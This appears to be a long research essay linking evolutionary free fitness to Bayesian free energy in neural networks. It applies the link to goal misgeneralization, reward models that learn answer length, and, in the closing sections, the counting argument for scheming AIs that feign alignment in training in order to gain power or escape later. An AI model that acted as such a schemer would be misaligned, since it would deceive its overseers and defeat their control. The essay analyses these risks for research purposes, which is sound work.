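The experiment gives one hint that the estimate of λ reflects more than behaviour. When Elliott and colleagues measured λ using only grids with the cheese in the corner, phases 2b and 3 both had zero regret. The estimate still often spiked or changed slope suddenly when the agent switched between them. The values varied a lot between seeds, so this is suggestive at best. If the signal held up, it could reveal a change of goal on data where the two goals lead to the same behaviour.

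### Mazes where the cheese is rarely elsewhere

The grid is a simplified version of one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), where random walls filled about a quarter of the cells. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10%, far below the range of Elliott and colleagues, and trained with PPO, a more elaborate method than REINFORCE. At these values of α, with cheese in the corner in more than about 90% of mazes, ordinary training ended with an agent that went to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere, instead of passing through this behavior temporarily.

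Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this outcome is compatible with nearly optimal training. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a corner-seeker loses nothing in mazes with the cheese in the corner and at most 1 in each of the remaining fraction α, so its average shortfall is at most α. Training that accepts any policy within ε of the best will therefore accept the corner-seeker if α is at most ε. The proof does not show which acceptable policy training will select.

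The free energy formula fills in both gaps, if one assumes that training follows it. It favours the simpler policy and sets the tolerance at ε = Δλ · log n / n. This tolerance shrinks with more data, so with ten times as much training, the agent should be able to learn the right goal from almost ten times fewer mazes with cheese elsewhere. The only evidence on this comes from a related task, in which the mouse has to find cheese that usually lies on a dish. Substantially longer training made the agent only slightly more robust there, less than the formula implies. The dish task also had a lower threshold, about 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a test by Langosco's group in which 2% of levels with a displaced coin were enough. These different thresholds could reflect different values of Δλ, but nobody has measured λ in these environments.

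Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy: repeatedly training the agent on the mazes where its regret is highest. A corner-seeking agent does worst in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the training mix shifts towards those mazes. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every version of this method produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of the underlying mazes had cheese elsewhere. The strongest version, which used exact values for the best possible return, worked in all three of their environments at every positive α they tried.

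The method raises the corner-seeker's regret in the formula without changing its λ, so the crossover comes earlier. The method depends on good estimates of regret. In a task with keys and chests, one version, which had to estimate the best return from past attempts, did worse than ordinary training. If no training maze has cheese outside the corner, the method has nothing to amplify unless it can create such mazes by editing existing ones.

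## What the two formulas share and where they differ

The regret of a policy, the loss of a network and the log fitness of a binding site all appear in the same kind of exponential, so a result about one should translate to the others. A search of preprints found no paper that joins free fitness to singular learning theory, so the translation below rests on the algebra. Levine comes closest, in a footnote about genotypes that have the same phenotype but differ in how readily they evolve. He compares them to AI systems that behave identically but differ in how well people can understand them.

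### Matching the terms

| Role | Evolution with rare mutations | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single state | Genotype g | Parameter setting w |
| Group of states | Phenotype | Region of solutions |
| Weight without selection or data | Neutral distribution p₀ | Prior φ |
| Score of a state | Log fitness f | Minus the loss, −L |
| Inverse temperature | ν, about 2N_e | nβ, or n when β = 1 |
| Weight with selection or data | Stationary distribution | Posterior |
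| Size of a group | S = log Ω | About −λ · log n |
| Score of a group | Φ = f + S/ν, maximised | F_n/n ≈ L + λ · log n / n, minimised |
| Average shortfall from the best | Load | Excess loss |

Dividing F_n by n and reversing the sign gives −L − λ · log n / n. This gives the row for the size of a group. The term −λ · log n corresponds to S in Φ = f + S/ν. It is the logarithm of n^(−λ), which is, up to a constant, the share of the prior on parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the best.

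The neutral distribution and the prior play the same role in the two formulas. Mutation produces the neutral distribution, and biologists can measure it, but a statistician chooses the prior. A prior that favours one solution two to one is therefore an assumption that someone else may reject, unlike a two-to-one mutation bias, which is a fact about a species.

### The density of near-optimal states

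Let D be the amount by which a state falls short of the best one, in log fitness or in loss. Let ρ(D) be the density of states at that shortfall, meaning the number of genotypes, or the amount of prior volume, per unit of D. (If mutation favours some genotypes, ρ counts them with their neutral weights.) A state at D has e^(−νD) times the weight of a best state, so

Z = (weight of a best state) × ∫ ρ(D) · e^(−νD) dD.

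In learning, nβ replaces ν. The integral is the Laplace transform of ρ, and only one density can produce a given transform, so knowing the normaliser at every ν is equivalent to knowing the density at every D. Which states are neighbours and how many valleys lie between them affect how long a population or a sampler takes to settle, but not the load it settles at.

The load is minus the derivative of the logarithm of the integral. Kinney uses this relation to work back from the normaliser, which is easy to write down for an additive landscape, to the number of sequences near the peak. Watanabe goes in the other direction, using algebraic geometry to find the volume near the best parameters and then deriving the normaliser from it.

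The cases so far involve three shapes of ρ. In the table, M is the number of states at the first step below the best one, and a is a constant that grows with the square root of the sequence length.

| Shape near the best state | Log of the number or volume of states within D | Log of the integral | Load | Effect of doubling ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap Δ below one best state | 0 up to Δ, then log(1 + M) | log(1 + M · e^(−νΔ)) | About M · Δ · e^(−νΔ) | Divides the load by about e^(νΔ) |
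| Volume law | λ · log D | −λ · log ν | λ/ν | Divides the load by 2 |
| Power law with exponent ½ | a · √D | a²/(4ν) | a²/(4ν²) | Divides the load by 4 |

The fixed-gap case covers the machine with 1,001 settings and a binding site where every mismatch carries the same penalty. Raising b from 100 to 200 cuts the machine's average loss from 0.0043 to 0.0000002. The volume law holds for Fisher's model, with λ = k/Q, and for the singular models of learning theory. The power law holds for additive landscapes in which the gap between the best and second-best letter varies smoothly from position to position.

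For the power law, maximizing a√D − νD over D gives a load of a²/(4ν²). More generally, if the log of the density grows as D^α, the same step gives a load that falls as ν^(−1/(1 − α)). Kinney's two empirical landscapes had α of about 0.40, so the load falls as ν^(−1.67), and doubling ν divides it by about 3.2. The load approaches the 1/ν scaling of the volume law as α approaches 0, and falls faster than any fixed power of ν as α approaches 1, as it does with a fixed gap.

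A load can also fall more slowly than 1/ν. Nourmohammad and colleagues study populations without recombination, in which individuals vary in a trait under selection for an optimum. Average fitness falls in proportion to the trait's variance D, so it would be highest with no variation, but mutation keeps producing more. Under mutation and drift alone, the density of populations with a small variance contains the factor e^(−a/D), with a different constant a. If selection of strength s multiplies this density by e^(−sD), the most likely variance is near √(a/s). Making selection four times as strong, at a fixed population size and mutation rate, then only halves that variance.

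The Pythia language model behaved similarly. Its estimated λ rose fifteenfold over a hundredfold rise in inverse temperature, so its excess loss fell only about sevenfold. Under a volume law with a fixed λ, it would have fallen a hundredfold.

A load that comes from a finite set of genotypes cannot follow the volume law forever. The earlier example had a trait with 100 sites that each add 0 or 1, and an optimum of 70. At c = 50, an exact sum over the trait's whole-number values gives a load of 0.54/ν, close to the 0.57/ν of the continuous formula. At c = 250, the continuous formula gives 0.52/ν, but the exact load is only 0.0012/ν, because selection is now strong enough to distinguish 70 from 69 and nearly every population has a trait value of exactly 70. A network's parameters vary continuously, apart from rounding in the computer, so its volume law does not break down in this way.

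### Counting traits and measuring λ

The estimate of the number of traits in a virus and the estimate of λ for a network are one calculation. Under the volume law the load is λ/ν, so multiplying the load by the inverse temperature gives λ:

k/Q = ν · load and λ̂ = nβ · (excess loss).

On the curve that Tenaillon and colleagues fitted to the virus ΦX174, a population with N_e = 150 has 86% of the maximum fitness, so its log fitness is 0.151 below the maximum. Multiplying this difference by ν = 2N_e − 2 = 298 gives 45, their estimate of k/Q. For a network trained on a million samples, nβ is about 72,000 at β = 1/log n. If the parameters sampled around the trained network have an average loss 0.001 higher than the trained network's loss, λ̂ is about 72.

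The two measurements find the best value to subtract in different ways. The virologists estimated the maximum fitness along with k/Q, while the network measurement uses the loss after training, which may not be a minimum.

Measurements at two inverse temperatures, b₁ and b₂, remove the baseline from the calculation, because it cancels from the difference:

λ = (loss₁ − loss₂) / (1/b₁ − 1/b₂).

The fitted curve for the virus VSV has log fitness 0.545 below the maximum at ν = 18 and 0.083 below it at ν = 118. Dividing the difference, 0.461, by 1/18 − 1/118 ≈ 0.0471 gives about 9.8, which matches the fitted 10 within rounding. For a network, sampling at two temperatures would remove the dependence on the exact loss at w*, but it would not help if the sampler moved into a region with a different λ.

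Both estimates assume the volume law, and repeating the measurement at several inverse temperatures tests that assumption. If the law holds, the product of ν and the load should be the same at each one. On an additive landscape with exponent ½, the product would instead equal a²/(4ν), so a biologist who applied the formula from Fisher's model would infer ten times as many traits at N_e = 50 as at N_e = 500.

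Even where the law holds, the product combines two quantities in a single number. k/Q does not separate the number of traits from the shape of the peak, and a λ of 8.5 could likewise mean 17 directions in which the loss rises as the square of the distance or 34 in which it rises as the fourth power. Both k/Q and λ also leave out whatever has no effect, whether a trait that selection no longer acts on or a parameter that the data do not constrain.

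Biologists and machine-learning researchers have both begun to measure the complexity of a system's parts instead of assigning one number to the whole. *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* suggests replacing the single number for an organism with the distribution of complexity over its genes, and reports that this distribution ranks species in the expected order of complexity. Machine-learning researchers similarly measure a separate λ for each component of a network, as in the Pythia model.

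### Noise and evidence

ν and n occupy the same place in the exponent, but increasing ν weakens drift without adding information about the environment, whereas increasing n adds evidence. New samples change the loss L_n itself, while log fitness is the same function whatever the population size.

Raising β with the data fixed corresponds to raising ν, because both concentrate the distribution on whatever the current score favours. Raising n does this too, but it also brings L_n closer to the true expected loss. For example, suppose a coin lands heads on both of two tosses. With a uniform prior and β = 1, the posterior for the chance of heads w is proportional to w². Setting β to 100 makes it proportional to w²⁰⁰, with an average of 0.995. Two hundred heads in 200 tosses, with β = 1, give exactly the same posterior. That confidence is justified after 200 tosses but not after two, because a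 fair coin lands heads twice in a row a quarter of the time.

For a population in a constant environment, the score has no such uncertainty. A comparable uncertainty would arise if the environment varied from one generation to the next, because selection over a short history could then favour a genotype that is not the best on average.

The exponential form also needs more justification in evolution than in learning, where it follows from Bayes's rule. It holds when mutations are rare, a regime that covers sequences of up to about ten letters when N · μ is around 0.01. Nourmohammad and colleagues identify a second regime, where recombination reshuffles genes so fast that each position evolves almost independently and the equation for genotype frequencies has an exponential solution.

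Between these regimes, without recombination, the joint distribution of a population's average trait value and its variance becomes stationary but never reaches equilibrium, because probability keeps circulating within it. Simulations confirmed that the separate distribution of each quantity still follows an exponential formula to a good approximation. A population that meets the conditions eventually approaches its stationary distribution, whereas gradient descent need not approach the posterior.

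### Fixed counts and shrinking volumes

The number of genotypes that produce a phenotype does not depend on the population size. If two phenotypes are equally fit and one has 100 times as many genotypes, that phenotype is 100 times as likely at every ν. By contrast, if two regions of parameter space have equal losses and differ in λ but not in their other constants, the odds favoring the region with the lower λ grow as n^Δλ. When λ differs by 1, the odds are 100 to 1 at 100 samples and 10,000 to 1 at 10,000. They grow because the relevant volume near each solution shrinks as n grows, and it shrinks faster where λ is higher.

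The crossover formulas ν* = ΔS/Δf and n*/log n* = Δλ/ΔL differ because the shrinking volume introduces a logarithm in the second.

This contrast is between discrete and continuous states, and each field has examples of both. In Fisher's model, two equally high fitness peaks with different shapes behave like the parameter regions, and the odds between them change as a power of ν. A learner that chooses among M separate predictors behaves like a population moving among genotypes, and its log M penalty stays the same however much data it has.

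*Programs as Singularities* (2025) connects the two by placing Turing machines, which are discrete, idealised computer programs, inside a continuous space of parameters. Each program then has a λ that reflects its internal structure, so two programs that solve the same problem can have different posterior weights, although a plain count would give each a weight of one. In the paper, λ is only the starting point of a theory, and the smaller terms of the free energy are also expected to matter for program synthesis, the task of finding a program that fits given data.

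The growth as n^Δλ also requires the two solutions to have equal loss on the actual samples, not only on average. Levine states the result for parameters that all reproduce the true distribution exactly, so their losses on any sample are identical. Suppose two solutions are wrong in different ways but have the same expected loss, and the difference between their losses on a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in n · L_n then has a standard deviation of 0.1 · √n. For Δλ = 5 and 10,000 samples, that is 10, compared with a volume term of 46. For a million samples, it is 100 compared with 69, so sampling noise can outweigh the volume term. This noise does not arise between phenotypes with identical fitness.

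### A fixed target and a moving one

Iwasa's free fitness rises over time towards a maximum that stays fixed while the environment and population size are constant. A Bayesian learner's target is the posterior, which changes with every new sample. The free energy F_n also moves in what looks like the wrong direction. For the coin with a uniform prior, it rises from log 2 after one head to log 3 after two and log 4 after three.

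F_n increases because it adds up the learner's surprise at each sample. After two heads, the averaged prediction for another head is 3/4, so the surprise at seeing one is log(4/3), the difference between log 4 and log 3. This is why a Bayesian learner's expected excess error on new data is about λ/n, the derivative of λ · log n, which has the same form as the load λ/ν.

Iwasa's theorem has a counterpart for a sampler running on a fixed dataset. Langevin dynamics is a Markov process whose stationary distribution is the posterior, so the KL divergence from the distribution of its states to the posterior never increases. In learning, the number of sampler steps and the number of samples can therefore increase separately, whereas in a population of constant size only the number of generations increases. If the population grows, ν increases, as n does when samples are added, but the genotypes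 take on the order of 1/μ generations to adjust to each increase. In a population that has just expanded, the stationary distribution for its present size may describe its genotypes poorly.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

De Vladar and Barton caution that there are several ways to draw a precise analogy between evolution and physics, and that this limits what any one of them can show. Analogies between evolution and learning theory have the same problem. Cosma Shalizi, Marc Harper and Dániel Czégel, among others, have matched the number of samples to the number of generations instead of the population size.

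Consider a population so large that drift is negligible, with no mutation. If x_i is the share of type i, w_i its fitness and w̄ the average fitness, one generation of selection gives

new x_i = x_i · w_i / w̄.

Biologists call this the replicator equation, here in discrete time. It is Bayes's rule, with the old share as the prior, fitness as the likelihood, average fitness as the probability of the data and the new share as the posterior. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to type A, whose members each leave 1.1 times as many offspring as the others do. After 50 generations, the odds of A have grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117, and its share is 54%. A statistician would also arrive at 54% after giving a hypothesis a prior probability of 1% and seeing 50 observations that are each 1.1 times as likely under it as under the alternative.

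After t generations with constant fitness, the share of each type is proportional to its starting share times exp(t · f_i). This is another Gibbs distribution, with time as the inverse temperature and the starting population as the reference distribution, so the results for ν carry over. In the earlier example, the fitter phenotype has 100 genotypes, the common one has 10,000, and their log fitnesses differ by 0.001. If a very large population starts with equal numbers of every genotype, the fitter phenotype overtakes the common one after 4,600 generations, the same number as ν*. In Fisher's model with ten traits, a population that starts widely spread around the optimum is about 0.5% below its maximum fitness after 1,000 generations, which is also the drift load at ν = 1,000.

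For any Gibbs distribution, average log fitness rises with the inverse temperature at a rate equal to the variance in log fitness. When the inverse temperature is ν, this describes how average log fitness differs between populations of different sizes. When time takes the place of ν, it is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which says that selection raises average fitness at a rate set by the variance in fitness.

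The matching also explains why the cost of selection, the number of individuals who must fail to reproduce before a favourable variant takes over, does not depend on how strong selection is. J. B. S. Haldane showed this in 1957, and as de Vladar and Barton recount, Kimura later pointed out that the cost equals the information gained by fixing the variant. In the replicator equation, the logarithm of the variant's share grows each generation by log w_i − log w̄, the amount by which the population's average fitness lags behind the variant's on a log scale. The sum of these lags until the variant takes over is minus the logarithm of its starting share. For a variant that starts at one in a million, the cost is 13.8, whether its advantage is 1% or 10%.

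Likewise, a Bayesian learner's total surprise exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior probability. In a continuous model, any single parameter setting has zero prior probability, so the bound uses the total prior probability of the settings whose loss is within 1/n of the best. That probability is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is about λ · log n. According to de Vladar and Barton, the relation between the cost of selection and information holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination.

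*Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives the matching a physical basis. It describes organisms that each carry a probabilistic model of their environment and live by converting free energy into work. Free energy here has its thermodynamic meaning, which free fitness lacks. An organism reproduces in proportion to the work it obtains, so the shares of the different models in the population follow Bayes's rule, and an organism's growth rate exceeds the average by its extra work divided by the temperature.

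*Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) goes further and recasts evolution as the minimisation of variational free energy. The identity for the Gibbs distribution shows what this amounts to for one generation of selection. Among all possible populations x, the next one minimises

(average of −log w under x) + KL(x‖current population).

This is Iwasa's free fitness with the sign reversed and ν set to 1, except that the reference distribution is the current population instead of the distribution that mutation would produce. In each generation, selection moves the population slightly away from the reference, and the result becomes the new reference. In Iwasa's formula, the reference never changes.

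The matching can also include mutation and drift, but in different roles. If individuals mutate after selection, the update has the same form as a statistician's update for a hidden quantity that may change between observations, and mutation corresponds to that change. If the next generation is a random draw of N offspring, the population behaves like a particle filter, a computer method that approximates a posterior with a limited number of samples. N is then the number of particles, so a larger N makes the approximation more accurate without changing the posterior, whereas in the matching with free fitness a larger N changes the posterior itself.

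The two matchings also involve different distributions. With ν, the distribution covers the genotypes that one nearly uniform population might have in the far future, regardless of where the population started. With time, it covers the types within one mixed population and always depends on their starting shares. A type that was absent at the start can never appear, just as a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior probability of zero whatever the evidence.

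A more general approach starts from the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses it to derive a single law for natural selection and learning algorithms. This law describes how a system changes over time, which the normaliser does not determine.

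### Evolution as learning

Vitaly Vanchurin, Yuri Wolf, Eugene Koonin and Mikhail Katsnelson propose a third correspondence in *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*. They divide the variables of any learning system into trainable ones, such as the weights of a network, and non-trainable ones, such as its training data. In evolution the genotype is trainable and the environment is not. An organism's loss can be any measure of how badly it recognises and predicts the environment, and evolution lowers the average loss.

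Vanchurin and co-authors then postulate that, for a given genotype, the states of the environment follow a Gibbs distribution in which the loss plays the role of energy. They call the normalising integral macroscopic fitness. It runs over the environment while the genotype stays fixed, so the entropy in their free energy measures the variety of environmental states an organism faces, whereas S in free fitness measures the number of genotypes. Having ten thousand times as many genotypes would not increase a phenotype's macroscopic fitness under this definition. But they also describe macroscopic fitness as a sum over all genome sequences that can survive in a given environment. That sum would be close to the normaliser of free fitness, but it does not follow from the integral they define.

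Their table of correspondences pairs effective population size with the number of neurons in a network and the number of molecules in a gas. It lists temperature separately, whereas population size acts as the inverse temperature when free fitness is matched to free energy. They also introduce an "evolutionary potential", the work needed to add a new trainable variable such as a gene, for which they find no counterpart in conventional machine learning. They use it to model major transitions, including the origin of life, as phase transitions in which the number of variables can change. Neither Φ nor F_n describes such changes, because both compare states within a fixed space of sequences or parameters.

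A population's distribution approaches a maximum of free fitness, while a posterior sampler approaches a minimum of variational free energy. Vanchurin and co-authors argue that because learning reduces entropy, an evolving system settles at a saddle point of free energy, which is a minimum with respect to variables that no longer affect fitness and a maximum with respect to those still adapting. They base this on the "second law of learning" from their earlier work, under which the total entropy of a learning system never increases.

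Iwasa's theorem allows entropy to rise or fall. In the codon example, entropy rises if all populations start with the preferred codon and falls if they start evenly divided between the two. A test of the second law of learning in evolution would have to specify which variables count as learning. The division into adaptable and neutral variables leaves some choice, because a variable can move between the two classes over long periods.

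## What the two formulas say about which goals are selected

A mouse that seeks the corner and a mouse that seeks the cheese earn the same reward as long as the cheese stays in the corner. We can apply the two formulas to such a pair by treating each goal as a macrostate, the set of all genotypes or parameter settings that produce behaviour aimed at it. Two goals are distinct if they lead to different behaviour in at least one possible situation. If no such situation comes up in the selecting environment, the goals have equal fitness or equal loss there, and only the sizes of the two sets can favour one over the other.

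The philosopher Jerry Fodor used frogs to illustrate this problem, as Belrose and Pope recount in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). If nearly every small black dot in the air is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same number of flies and leave the same number of offspring. Fodor concluded that natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that the frogs have no precise inner goal to select, because people infer goals from regularities in behaviour. Defining a goal as a macrostate is compatible with their view, since it groups genotypes by the behaviour they produce. Under this definition, the two frogs have different goals only if they behave differently in some situation, such as when an experimenter flicks black pellets across the tank.

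### Motives in evolution

If two motives are equally fit, the one with more genotypes is more likely by a factor of e^ΔS, whatever the population size. With ΔS = 8, that factor is about 3,000. About six DNA positions are enough to produce this difference if one motive requires a particular letter at each and the other works with any of the four. Each such position lowers the first motive's entropy by log 4 ≈ 1.39.

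If the rarer motive is also slightly fitter, the two are equally probable when its advantage in log fitness is ΔS/ν. For N_e = 10,000, ν is about 20,000, so the threshold is 8/20,000 = 0.0004. The rarer motive is then more probable only if animals with it leave more than 1.0004 times as many offspring as animals with the other motive.

| Effective population size | Threshold advantage | Odds if the advantage is 0.0002 | Odds if the advantage is 0.001 |
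|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 2,000 to 1 for the numerous motive | 400 to 1 for the numerous motive |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 55 to 1 for the numerous motive | 160,000 to 1 for the fitter motive |
| 100,000 | 0.00004 | 8 × 10¹³ to 1 for the fitter motive | more than 10⁸³ to 1 for the fitter motive |

Organisms often pursue proxies of fitness, such as sweet food, rather than fitness itself. The usual explanation is that sweet food was nutritious in the environment where the taste for it evolved, so nothing selected against the proxy. Free fitness implies that among proxies that work equally well, the one produced by the most genotypes should be the most common. A proxy can also be more common than a better motive if the better motive's advantage is below ΔS/ν. Because ΔS/ν shrinks as populations grow, species with small populations should have cruder proxies than similar species with large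 ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use natural selection as an analogy for AI training when they argue that AIs trained by present methods would have preferences very unlike ours. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that their argument is closer to an extended metaphor than to a theory that data could refute. The predicted link between population size and the quality of proxies could at least be tested in animals, although the result would not transfer directly to AI.

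The calculation is weak evidence about the motives of real animals, because nobody knows how many genotypes produce any given motive. The threshold is proportional to ΔS, so if ΔS were 80 instead of 8, the threshold would rise to 0.004. We can count the sequences that make a ten-letter binding site work, but a motive depends on how the brain develops and what the animal learns. A genotype that produces a taste for sweet food in an animal raised one way may not do so in an animal raised another way, so the count would change with the environment.

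Equilibrium is also doubtful, because the DNA of a slowly breeding animal can take more than a billion years to reach it, which is longer than animals have existed. The condition that mutations are rare may fail too. With N_e = 10,000 and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the product ℓ · μ · N_e is 0.01 for a motive that depends on 100 positions, but 1 for one that depends on 10,000. These problems invalidate the figure of 0.0004, but the direction of the bias may still be right, since mutation produces common phenotypes sooner than rare ones even far from equilibrium.

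### Goals in a trained network

When two goals have equal loss, the posterior increasingly favours the one with the smaller λ as data accumulate. Levine points out that nothing in the theory ensures that this is the intended goal. It may be a shortcut that matches the intended behaviour on the training data and fails elsewhere, in which case more data of the same kind make the problem worse.

When the losses differ, the solution the posterior prefers depends on the amount of data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) considers a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one with a slightly lower loss. The developers have specified the task perfectly, in the sense that the behaviour they want scores best, but with few samples the posterior may still prefer the misaligned solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that SGD behaves at each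 step like the posterior for some number of samples, and that this number grows during training. If so, the network will go through a misaligned period, and it will stay misaligned if training stops too early.

We can estimate how many examples it takes for the intended goal to be favored over the wrong one. Suppose that k of the n training examples distinguish the two goals. On each of these, a network with the intended goal is almost certain of the right answer, while a network with the wrong goal gives it a probability of 1%. Each such example therefore adds about log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the wrong goal's total loss. The intended goal is favored when 4.6 · k exceeds Δλ · log n, where Δλ is how much higher its λ is. If Δλ is 10, that takes about 30 examples out of a million, or 45 out of a billion.

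Actual training seems to need many more distinguishing examples, since the coin and cheese agents learned the intended goal only when at least about 1% of levels distinguished the two goals. The comparison is rough because those agents learned from rewards.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe that the common methods for aligning language models, such as fine-tuning on instructions and training on human preferences, all work by changing the training data. Developers therefore influence a network's internal workings only indirectly. Tests on familiar inputs cannot reveal those workings, since two networks can do equally well on such tests but compute their answers differently.

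Data can change which goal is selected even where the competing goals agree. The examples in the estimate above raise the loss of the wrong goal, but other examples raise or lower λ. For example, Wang and Murfet added bracket strings that both rules classify correctly, and every network learned to count. A developer who adds harmless-looking examples may therefore shift a network towards a goal that nobody tested for.

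Elliott and colleagues suggest a case where this matters. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to score well on it. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to measure length instead of quality. Where length predicts the choices about as well as quality does, the formula favours whichever rule has the smaller λ. Training the language model on these scores then amplifies the bias towards length.

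Elliott and colleagues also apply the formula to agents that train in many different environments. Such an agent could learn a separate behaviour for each environment, or one habit that helps in most of them, such as acquiring resources or control. They suggest that the habit may be simpler to represent. Suppose, using invented values, that λ is 300 for the separate behaviours and 50 for the habit. After a million trajectories, the posterior gives more weight to the habit if its regret exceeds that of the separate behaviours by less than 0.0035. The argument depends on the habit being simpler for the network to represent.

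### Simple in words and simple for a network

The phrases "move right" and "go to the coin" are about equally short, but we can infer little about λ from their length. Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension and asks how likely a two-layer network is to follow each rule. For linear policies, the input encoding determines the answer, regardless of the random starting weights. For networks of finite width, the question is open, even with only two hidden units.

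A small example shows how much the encoding can matter. An agent on a line receives one number x, the distance to the coin, which is negative if the coin is to the left. The agent moves right if w · x + b is positive. It always moves right if w = 0 and b is positive, and it goes to the coin if b = 0 and w is positive. In training the coin is always at least one cell to the right, so both rules fit the data perfectly.

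Gradient descent on the usual loss for yes-or-no decisions pushes the ratio w/b towards the smallest value of x in training. If x is measured in cells, that value is 1, and the trained agent turns left for any coin more than one cell to its left. If x is measured in tens of cells, the value is 0.1, and the agent turns left only for coins more than 100 cells to its left, so on a level of ordinary size it always moves right. The two cases have the same data and the same two rules, and differ only in the unit of length.

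This example concerns gradient descent rather than λ, because the model's loss keeps falling as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. But λ similarly depends on the architecture and the data, and in Lau and colleagues' example it was lower for a random lookup table than for a simple function. A short description of a goal in English is therefore not enough to show that training favours the goal because it is simple.

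### The counting argument for scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines scheming as performing well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later, either for the model itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that has coherent goals, understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and was trained with current methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

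One of his arguments is based on counting goals. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning high reward now helps it achieve that goal later. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits the argument is not especially principled.

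Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all 992 answers. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly every other problem, yet trained networks do generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that training can also reach bad solutions, by deliberately training networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks often lay close to the good ones in parameter space.

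Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of 50%. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

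*Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, compares counting arguments with a creationist argument. Like Salisbury's calculation, the creationist argument starts from the vast number of possible proteins, and it concludes that evolution could not have found one that works. This amounts to setting ν to zero in the stationary distribution, which leaves out selection. Selection can keep a binding site working even though very few sequences work. The comparison fits claims about AIs picked at random better than it fits Carlsmith's argument, because Carlsmith counts only models that already earn high reward.

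### Counting parameters instead of goals

Neither formula gives every function or goal equal weight. The posterior starts from a prior over parameters, and a reader commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that simple functions correspond to more parameter settings than complicated ones. Mingard and colleagues found that the differences in parameter-space volume can be enormous.

The addition example shows why the number of bad functions hardly matters. Suppose half the prior weight belongs to networks that compute a random function, with all functions equally likely. The chance that such a network gets all 992 training answers right is 19,999⁻⁹⁹², or about e⁻⁹⁸²⁴. This is the combined share for all the bad functions, so it already accounts for their number. Networks that have learned to add will outweigh them after training if their own prior weight is above about e⁻⁹⁸²⁴. A solution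 with a λ of 1,000 would easily meet this condition, since its volume term at 992 samples is about 6,900, leaving out the constants, which is well below 9,824.

This penalty does not apply to schemers, so the parody does not refute Carlsmith's argument. A network that computes a random function gets the training answers right only by luck, while a schemer gets them right on purpose because it wants to seem aligned. As another reader says in the comments, every goal is compatible with the training data if the best way to achieve it is to give the right answers for now. The posterior odds of schemers against non-schemers then depend on their volumes.

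The number of goals a schemer could have still affects that volume, but only through a logarithm. Suppose there are M separate solutions, each a schemer with a different goal and a λ that is Δλ higher than the honest solution's. After n samples, the schemers together outweigh the honest solution only if M is larger than n^Δλ. With a million samples, a million goals make up for a disadvantage of 1 in λ, while a disadvantage of 10 would require 10⁶⁰ goals.

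If the goals vary continuously, λ already takes their number into account. Suppose the network stores its goal in 40 weights. An honest network needs particular values for all of them to earn high reward, so they add 20 to its λ. A schemer performs well whatever their values, so they add nothing. But the schemer also needs weights to work out that it is in training and that cooperating will earn high reward. Mistakes in this reasoning would increase the loss, so these weights add to its λ. If the reasoning takes 60 weights, they add 30, which makes the schemer's λ higher by 10, and the posterior strongly favours the honest network.

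The balance changes if the network would learn this reasoning anyway. A commenter argues that anyone asking about powerful AI already assumes a network that can deceive and plan for the long term. If the schemer then needs only 10 extra weights to connect its goal to these abilities, its λ is lower by 15. Carlsmith's estimate rests on a similar assumption, since it applies to models that already pursue goals and understand their situation.

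The behaviour that makes a schemer dangerous lowers its probability in a different way. The weights that would carry out a later betrayal may have no effect in training, so the data do not constrain them and they add nothing to λ. But the network is a schemer only if these weights have suitable values, which they do in only part of the prior volume. This divides the schemer's probability by a factor that does not grow with the data, like the number of genotypes in free fitness. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply once it sees a chance to escape.

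They also doubt that a network would store its goal separately. A network that could swap one goal for another would have to keep information that is useless for its current task, and training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. If the weights that represent the goal also have other functions, the training data constrain them even in a schemer. This leaves the schemer fewer free weights, so it loses much of its advantage in λ.

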